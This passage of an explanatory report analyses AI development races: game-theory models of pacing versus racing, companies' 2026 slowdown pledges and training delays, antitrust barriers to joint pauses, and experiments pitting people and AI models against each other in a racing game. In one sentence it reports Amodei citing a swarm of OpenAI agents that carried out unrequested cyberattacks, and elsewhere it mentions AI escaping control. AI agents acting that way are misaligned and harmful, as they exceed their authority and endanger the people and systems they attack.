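| 0.2 | 5 | 3.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.4 | 5 | 2 | Only pacing |

If the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety, λ in these cutoffs becomes an effective rate that depends on the whole course of the race.

The middle row describes a coordination game, so neither company can bring about joint pacing just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this range, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, finds that the rival keeps racing, and has to resume racing. It earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had never slowed.

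Pacing also requires a leader to give up its lead. In the equilibrium, the company in front waits at the safe level while the other races to catch up, and then both advance together. A company won't let a competitor catch up unless it is confident that the two will then advance together.

Companies that wait too long to slow down may not be able to. If their AI is already above the safe level, the danger continues while they pause, because the dangerous systems still exist. With a disaster rate of 0.2, two equally capable companies in the example would wait up to about 1.6 years for safety work to catch up. If safety work needed longer, both would gain more by racing.

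Faster safety research makes restraint easier in this model because companies give up less by slowing to a safe pace. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.05 and 0.15, and the companies in the middle row could no longer race forever. Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, found that faster safety research could backfire.

### When the best models are hidden

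The model so far assumes that each company can see exactly how capable the other is. To allow for unreleased models, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between finishing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A company that secretly starts racing can build a lead throughout the lag, and keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

The greater the danger, the more secrecy an agreement can tolerate. In the example, with a disaster rate of 0.2, companies can sustain pacing if the lag is shorter than about 2.9 years. With a rate of 0.12, just above the lower cutoff, the lag can be at most six months. Companies can sustain pacing with any lag if the rate is above the upper cutoff, but if it is below the lower cutoff, they can't sustain pacing even if they reveal everything.

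Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal research. That would help most where the danger is serious enough for both companies to want restraint, but not serious enough for either to slow down alone.

The model is probably too optimistic in assuming that both companies know exactly where the safe level is, so each can tell whether the other has crossed it. Real companies disagree about how dangerous their AI systems are, and a company that thinks it is pacing may look to its rival as if it is racing. On the other hand, the model assumes that companies care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would be more willing to pace.

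The model also has no finish line. More capable companies earn more, but nobody wins a prize for getting anywhere first.

### Why a lab ignores most of the danger it creates

Gan adds such a prize in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three labs in the same country are going through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. A larger share gets the lab through the period sooner but leaves less time for the safety research that makes every later model less dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

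A lab that speeds up adds to the risk that all the labs face. But it counts only the threat to its own profits, a third of the industry's total loss, and it keeps the whole benefit of finishing earlier. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

The labs are also competing for commercial leadership, and this part of the contest is zero-sum. A month's head start raises one lab's chance of winning and lowers its rivals' chances by the same amount in total. If all three labs finished a month earlier, their chances would stay the same.

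Gan measures the combined pressure by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. With *N* labs, the answer is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Gan sets *r* at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half. A lab that finishes a year before two equally fast rivals then has a 55 percent chance of the prize, compared with a third if all finish together.

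With three labs, the formula gives about 8.3 percent, so a lab will refuse to wait another month unless doing so reduces the total hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, by at least 0.083. If the labs chose a single speed together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0025, because the contest would no longer matter and they would count everyone's losses. If each lab counted only its own losses but the contest still didn't matter, the threshold would be 0.0075. The contest accounts for the rest of the increase to 0.083.

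| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule is the single research share that would maximize the three labs' combined profits. Under it, the labs would almost stop capability research for several years. If they also had to spend 25 percent of their compute on safety, instead of the 5 percent that Gan assumes, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

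The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions, not forecasts. Gan takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and then chooses the value of κ that makes three labs spend half their compute on research. The model therefore estimates only how much slower labs would collectively want to go if those assumptions were right, not how fast they will go.

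The difference between racing and coordinating is smaller if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25 percent risk for racing labs, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, and Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that the labs would then take about 48 months to reach AGI. The contest also accounts for less of the risk. Removing it while leaving the hazard externality closes 69 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 91 percent in the first case. These shares depend on which cause is removed first, and averaged over both orders they are 44 and 65 percent. If the risk from racing is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes the labs spend half their compute on research, so the model can't explain the race it assumes.

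In the table, adding labs makes the race more dangerous, even though Gan assumes that an extra lab doesn't increase the total danger at a given speed. This is because each lab bears a smaller share of the losses and has more rivals to take the prize from. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the labs may slow down somewhat as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

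### One careful lab, and a world without secrets

A lab that slows down alone can't achieve much in Gan's model. If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the level set by a common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 percent to 35 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would bring. Even this assumes the prize is large enough that rivals slow down when they face less competition. If the prize were less valuable, they might speed up in response to a slightly slower competitor.

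Open publication works much better, in theory. If every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, no lab could get ahead and there would be no race. Each lab's research would also speed up all the others, so each lab would have to weigh the extra danger this creates at every lab against the benefit of finishing sooner. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule.

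Gan calls this an ideal form of open source, because companies release real open-weight models late and keep much of their research secret. A lab that held back one important discovery would regain a reason to race. Gan's model leaves out foreign companies, which could use whatever the labs published.

The common rule has the same problem with foreign rivals. It would delay three labs in one country by more than four years, and China's best models trail America's by much less than that. American companies that followed the rule would soon fall behind unless Chinese companies slowed down too.

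Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety controls and audits that six American companies agreed to in September 2026. The Accord puts no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. But if it led every lab to raise the share of its compute it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The labs would undo some of the benefit by using all their remaining compute for capability research, since greater safety makes speed less dangerous.

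Gan's labs race towards a 75 percent chance of ruin, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies would hold back at far lower risks. Spread evenly over 18 months, a 75 percent chance is a disaster rate of about 0.92 a year, three times the upper cutoff in the earlier example. The difference is partly due to the prize, and partly because Gan's labs each choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. Gan's result is therefore a reasonable guide to what happens when labs can't see or respond to each other in time. If they can, voluntary restraint has a better chance than Gan's figures suggest, though a large enough prize could still make cheating worthwhile.

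### What the companies have done

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that AI could soon automate AI research and advance beyond people's ability to control it. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make it possible to pace AI development, but they did not promise to slow down themselves.

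Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He thought an extra year or two, used for safety research, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that companies first admit outside evaluators, then coordinate with each other in democratic countries, and finally seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators.

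On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). We would expect roughly this from companies in a coordination game, but also from companies that want to look responsible and don't expect anything to come of it, since agreeing in public is easy.

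Anthropic then went further and delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Announcing the delay on 30 November, Amodei said that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

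Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei. A company can lose sales if its next product comes out six weeks late, even if the delay has almost no effect on when AI becomes dangerous. But that is a poor tradeoff for anyone hoping that companies will slow down on their own, since Anthropic may lose a noticeable amount of sales to gain a few days of extra time.

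Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to Lifland, these waits would slow AI progress more than the training delay would. If followed throughout the takeoff period, the 14-day wait would postpone the arrival of AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, and the 60-to-90-day wait would postpone it by three and a half to five months.

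Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach similar figures for superintelligence. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, so they don't confirm each other. If they are even roughly right, neither policy would produce the delay of a year or two that Amodei hopes for.

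Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that the driver should stop, but he had thought Amodei was proposing to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the proposed speed to 85.

Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, because they think making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead will last. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

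The more important effect of Anthropic's delay may be on its rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, companies race because each expects the others to, and a company that accepts a loss to slow down gives its rivals a reason to revise that expectation. This would work only if the rivals could check that Anthropic had slowed down and were willing to follow. A training delay is also hard to interpret, because companies postpone training runs for many technical and commercial reasons.

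### Can companies race to the top?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offers a more hopeful theory of how one company can change the others, which he calls a "race to the top". The company shows that responsible practices are possible and puts competitors at a disadvantage if they don't adopt them. He distinguishes this from hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can copy, and its practices attract employees whom those companies would also like to hire. When candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

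In terms of the earlier models, this reduces how much a company gains by cutting safety, because a careless company loses some of its best researchers. The mechanism is plausible because skilled AI researchers are scarce, but the evidence is mostly Amodei's account of his own company.

Setting an example also seems to work better for some kinds of caution than others. A company can copy a safety test or a published method without slowing down much. But a rival that matches a slowdown gives up some of the advantage it was racing for, when it could get further ahead by keeping its pace. Many researchers may admire a company that holds back its next model, but many also want to work on the most capable model. Amodei no longer relies on example alone. His second essay proposes a law with mandatory testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

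Amodei also admits to a tension in the strategy, since being ahead gives a company more influence on the others but makes the whole field move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this to mean that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages its competitors to do both. He thinks that is a bad deal if even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He adds that a company can still set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes.

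This is a serious problem for the strategy. Anthropic would have to improve its rivals' safety by enough to make up for how much it speeds up the race, and nobody has measured either effect. Anthropic's delay is some evidence that it will give up part of its lead, but a company that thinks its influence depends on staying ahead will find it hard to give up much.

### Do they only want to police themselves?

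Other critics doubt that the companies want to slow down for safety's sake. Much of their suspicion comes from the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration says the companies want to protect themselves from competitors, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

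A company that wants a joint slowdown may be seeking profit rather than safety. Fudenberg and Koh assume that development costs nothing and that companies earn more when they advance together, so the companies in their model would never want to slow down unless there was some danger. Real companies spend billions of dollars on each new generation of AI models. If progress mostly takes customers from competitors instead of bringing in new revenue, they could all make more money by agreeing to spend less, even if AI were perfectly safe.

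A company gives better evidence when it accepts a disadvantage itself. Anthropic's delay is some evidence of this kind, since it binds nobody else. Some details of Amodei's proposed law are also evidence. He wants the government to be able to block releases and even internal training runs, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Someone who only wanted the industry to police itself would be unlikely to ask for these things.

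Industry leaders' calls for regulation would be less strange if the leaders wanted to keep out smaller competitors, who might find licensed testing and audits much harder to afford. But Huamani reports that President Trump asked why they would call for regulation that, strongly implemented, would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Regulation could protect the large companies or ruin them, depending on how legislators write it, so the details matter more than the companies' motives.

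The companies' offers to slow down also depend on conditions that may never be met. In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, did not think this was a genuine call to slow down and suspected that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. But a sincere company in a coordination game would also make a conditional offer, so Anthropic's sincerity could be tested only if the other developers accepted.

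### The law against slowing down together

In the United States, an agreement between AI companies to pause might be illegal. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh such an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the justification, including agreements among competitors to limit output. An agreement to stop developing and releasing new AI models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

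A company that slows down by itself is legally safe because it has made no agreement with its competitors. But a joint slowdown works better the more it resembles a contract. Companies need to commit to it, tell each other when they stop, check that the others have stopped, and respond if someone cheats. Felstead points out that these features would also help prove in court that the companies had an illegal agreement.

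In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies could slow down without an agreement if each watched the other and stayed slow for as long as the other did. But in a middle range of cases, racing is also stable, because each company would gladly slow down with the other but not alone. They then need some way to switch from racing to slowing down. The obvious way is to talk about it, which makes antitrust law a particular obstacle in these cases.

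Safety might not be an adequate defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more sympathetic if the danger was a global catastrophe, which would mostly harm people who never bought anything from an AI company. Felstead thinks the companies' lawyers would still hesitate, because losing could mean paying triple damages and even winning could take years.

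The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's September essay. Huamani reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which made the subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence was the public exchange between Amodei and the other executives, and they also cited the employees' letter from July. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own. Whether or not the claim has merit, the case shows that companies can face legal costs for discussing a slowdown in public, even before they agree on a maximum pace or a way to enforce it.

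Fear of antitrust law also discourages less drastic kinds of cooperation. Just Security reports that companies' lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly about security because the law is too unclear. Companies may exaggerate this problem, since it gives them an excuse not to cooperate. Altman wrote in September that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption to begin the work.

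Amodei asked for only "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but even that may be hard to get. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts whose views appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose a formal exemption, and one noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. But many of them would welcome government guidance. For example, companies could describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which would say whether the department expected to challenge the plan.

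Companies could reduce the legal risk by each signing a separate contract with the same auditor, an arrangement Felstead discusses. The auditor would test each company's models and tell the company to pause if they prove too dangerous. This is easier to defend than a pact between the companies, although one company's failed test could still delay another's product. A government letter approving the arrangement would help, but state attorneys general and private customers could still sue.

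Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of capability. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Such a law would also bind companies that do not want to slow down, which no voluntary agreement can do. But Felstead considers it the least likely solution in the near term.

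## How do people and AI models behave in a simulated race?

In most of the race models so far, competitors understand their incentives and act on them. Real competitors may instead copy whatever seems to work, or take risks because they are falling behind. Researchers have studied this by modelling races in which strategies spread through imitation, and by asking people and AI models to play a simple racing game.

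### Strategies that spread by imitation

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of 100 teams that race in pairs. The first team to complete a fixed number of development steps wins a large prize, and in each round the two teams split some market revenue in proportion to their speed. A careful team pays for safety work and completes one step per round. A careless team pays nothing for safety and completes *s* steps per round, but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it earned.

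No team in this model works out its best strategy. Now and then a team compares its average earnings with another team's and copies that team's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β × difference in earnings))

where β measures how closely imitation follows success. Occasionally a team tries a strategy at random. A team can always be careful, always be careless, or reciprocate, which means starting carefully and then copying its rival's last move.

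When the finish line is near, the prize matters far more than the revenue. Suppose *s* is 1.5 and *p* is 60 percent, and earnings per round are measured as a fraction of what a lone careful winner would get. Two careful teams earn 0.5 each, and two careless teams earn 0.3 each. If a careless team races a careful one, the careless team earns 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, because it finishes in two thirds of the time but has only a 40 percent chance of keeping the prize, and the careful team earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and carelessness takes over the population even though every team would earn more if all were careful.

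The same thing happens whenever *p* is between about 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, caution spreads by itself. With five teams in each race, caution spreads only above 94 percent, because one careless team can take the prize from all the others. Below 33 percent, two careless teams earn more than two careful ones, and Han and colleagues conclude that safety rules would do harm. But they count only the teams' own earnings, so their conclusion doesn't apply to an accident that would hurt the public.

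Reciprocity doesn't help in a short race. A reciprocating team falls behind a careless one in the first round, then moves at the same speed and never catches up. If the race takes a million steps instead of a hundred, the prize hardly matters compared with the revenue, so a reciprocating team loses almost nothing to a careless rival and does well against another reciprocating team. With no monitoring and the payoffs that Han and colleagues use, reciprocity can outcompete carelessness once *p* passes 25 percent, while unconditional caution can do so only once *p* passes 64 percent.

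The 25 percent figure is too favourable to reciprocity. A team that reciprocates against a careless rival is also careless after the first round, yet the formulas include no risk of a setback for it. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 50 percent. Reciprocity would still do better than unconditional caution, but by much less.

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, argues that the model supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about race rhetoric, because developers who hear that AGI is imminent may behave as they would in a short race.

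Han and colleagues also consider setbacks that destroy a careful rival's earnings along with the careless team's. This makes little difference in a short race, because a careful team that meets a careless one has already lost the prize. In a long race, it makes carelessness somewhat more common. The careless team already bore the full risk to itself, so extending the damage to its rival makes caution less rewarding without further deterring carelessness.

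### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this model into an online game. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Each person played one race against a stranger, both acting as companies competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Both then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk.

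Each round also paid points. The table gives a player's own payoff.

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Play Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Play Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* explains the rule behind these numbers. The players split a market, here worth 4 points a round, in proportion to their speed, and a Safe player gives up 1 point for safety.

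The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race would last nine rounds. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of their moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. A player who lost the race always kept their points.

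The type of game depends on the maximum risk. If each player sticks to one choice for the whole race, the expected total payoffs are as follows.

| Own choice, rival's choice | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, the race is a coordination game. It would be a prisoner's dilemma only at a maximum risk between about 13 and 51 percent, a range the experiment did not test.

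But players could change their choice every round, and a lead of half a step was enough to win. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds wins the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, that player's risk of a setback is only 10 percent and their expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. So players in every group had a strong incentive to get slightly ahead.

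### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe play.

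After seeing these results, the researchers added the 10 percent group, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for players' characteristics. The researchers also ran the groups at different times, and 69 percent of the people in the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the others. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that even a large change in risk affects how people race.

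Simple evolutionary theory predicts the players' choices poorly. Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth strategy, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival. If players reliably imitate success, the share of Unsafe moves should be about 99 percent at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. To fit the real choices, the model must include so much noise that a player has only about a 62 percent chance of copying a strategy that earns 50 points more.

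The more interesting findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. They used 2,888 decisions to estimate what made an Unsafe move more likely. These are the coefficients from their fullest regression, with what each implies for the odds of playing Unsafe.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Odds of playing Unsafe | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival just played Unsafe | 0.607 | × 1.84 | 0.002 |
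| One step further ahead | −0.296 | × 0.74 | 0.048 |
| Own first move was Unsafe | 0.217 | × 1.24 | below 0.1 |
| Own last move was Unsafe | −0.193 | × 0.82 | not significant |

The first effect would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 percent to about 65 percent if the player's own last move was Safe, and by somewhat more if it was Unsafe. People answered an Unsafe move with one of their own, which looks like the reciprocity in the evolutionary model. It also resembles the way people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so it may have little to do with races in particular.

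The size of the effect is uncertain. In the type of analysis the researchers originally planned, which allows for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). That analysis may understate reciprocity, because two people who provoke each other will both play Unsafe more often, and this can be counted as a difference between pairs. The simpler analysis may overstate reciprocity. Neither analysis can show how much one player's choice caused the other's, because the rival's moves were not assigned at random.

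The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players have just played Safe. If a player has just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the same regression implies that being further ahead makes another Unsafe move slightly more likely. In a simpler regression that estimates a single effect of race position across all situations, players who are ahead also play Unsafe slightly more often, though that result is not statistically significant. Players may well take risks to catch up, but this experiment doesn't show that they generally do.

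Players who opened with Unsafe tended to play it more often later, even after accounting for what their rival did. In the regression that left out players' recent moves and positions, the coefficient for opening with Unsafe was 0.291 and statistically significant. This could mean that an aggressive start makes the rest of the race more aggressive, or just that some people are more aggressive than others.

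### The same race with AI models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to AI models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). They described the rules and the state of the race in a prompt, asked for a move, and used a separate program to calculate the results. Each model played against copies of itself. For the two-player game, the researchers compared 60 players from each of seven models with 340 people from the earlier experiment.

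| Player | Unsafe moves in first five rounds | Best predictor of Unsafe play |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Level of risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% | Level of risk for two, rival's last move for one |

GPT-5.4-nano and people have almost the same average, but they played differently. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight in a statistical model of people's choices, but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was close to people on this measure, at 51 percent, but played Unsafe much less often.

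People's play also varied far more than any single model's. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among people, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. Researchers who want to use AI models as cheap substitutes for people in studies of races may therefore learn little more from a hundred copies of one model than from a few.

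Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in essentially every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and in almost none when it was 90 percent. Its overall average implies that it mostly played Safe at 60 percent too. If both players stick to one choice, this pattern gives them the highest joint payoff in each condition. But copies of the same model tend to make the same choice, so Opus could get good results here without being able to cooperate with a rival that makes decisions differently.

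The Gemini models all played Unsafe less often as the risk rose. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, played Unsafe in every round at 10 percent risk and in 54 percent of moves at 90 percent risk. GPT-5-nano hardly responded to the risk.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of moves, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, but this result is hard to interpret because the payoffs also changed with the number of players. If everyone plays Safe, each player gains a third of a point per round with three players, gains nothing with four, and loses 0.2 points with five.

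In these larger races, GPT-5-nano seemed to take more risks when it was behind. It played Unsafe 33 percent of the time when last and 20 percent when leading or tied for the lead. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about equally often in every position.

Describing the company's executive in the prompt had a much larger effect than any of this. Changing the description from the least to the most willing to take risks raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that used such a model to plan its strategy might get advice that mostly reflects the attitude toward risk in its own prompt.

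We also don't know how well these models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs 17 percent. It played Unsafe on anywhere from none to up to a third of its moves, depending on the story used to describe the same game. Larger models probably understand the game better, but four of the seven in the main comparison are small, low-cost versions.

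### What a test of shared catastrophe would need

These experiments provide little evidence about the danger that gives rivals in the AGI race their strongest reason to cooperate, which is that the winner's AI could escape everyone's control. In the game, an Unsafe player could ruin only themselves, and only by winning or tying. At the highest risk, this made losing attractive. A player who started with Safe and then copied an always-Unsafe rival would finish half a step behind and keep about 17 points on average, while the winning rival would average only about 12 after accounting for the likely setback. In the AGI race, coming second would not protect a developer from an AI that nobody could control.

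Players also earned 2 points a round when both chose Unsafe, but only 1 when both chose Safe. The 9-point difference over nine rounds was small compared with the prize, but it gave people a reason to choose Unsafe that was unrelated to winning.

To test how people respond to a shared danger, the setback would need to hit both players, and each would need something valuable to lose at the start, such as 100 points. Without that, a Safe player who loses to an Unsafe one expects only 5.4 points, so they have little for a disaster to destroy. Suppose each player starts with 100 points, the maximum risk is 60 percent, and players choose Safe or Unsafe once for the whole race. With the other payoffs unchanged, a player could then expect the following.

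| Own choice, rival's choice | Setback hits only a winner or tied player | Setback hits both players |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 159 | 159 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 89 | 89 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 105 | 42 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 67 | 67 |

When the setback hits only a player who wins or ties, Safe is the better choice whatever the rival does. When it hits both players, the race becomes a coordination game, and Safe is better only if the rival's chance of playing Unsafe is below about 74 percent. Self-interested players should be less willing to play Safe when the danger is shared, because caution no longer protects them from a careless rival. People who want to avoid harming others might be more willing. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by randomly assigning people to the two versions and asking what they expect their rivals to do.

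Researchers could also run the game at a risk low enough to create a prisoner's dilemma, and make the payoffs for each round equal so that only the race rewards speed. To test whether falling behind causes recklessness, they could give randomly chosen players a head start. To measure reciprocity, they could have some people play against a computer that chooses its moves at random.

Someone deciding alone within two minutes for a £2 prize is in a very different position from a company's board or a government. Leaders have advisers and months to think, but they also answer to shareholders or voters, so it is hard to say whether they would be more careful. They can also talk to their rivals, which the people in this experiment could not do. A more realistic study would use teams with experience of such decisions, and let some of them make agreements and pay to inspect each other's work. For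 AI models, researchers would check that each one understands the game, then match different models against each other.

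## What have rivals agreed to so far, and can they check compliance?

Unlike the people in the racing experiment, AI companies and governments can make promises and inspect each other's work, and in 2026 they started to. So far they have made promises about safety practices and about what to tell each other when something goes wrong, but nobody has signed a limit on how fast to develop AI.

### The White House Accord

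On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls that each company should have. First, the company should monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and make sure that they don't hack into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor should check them again. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

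The Accord creates no new legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said much the same as Amodei, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

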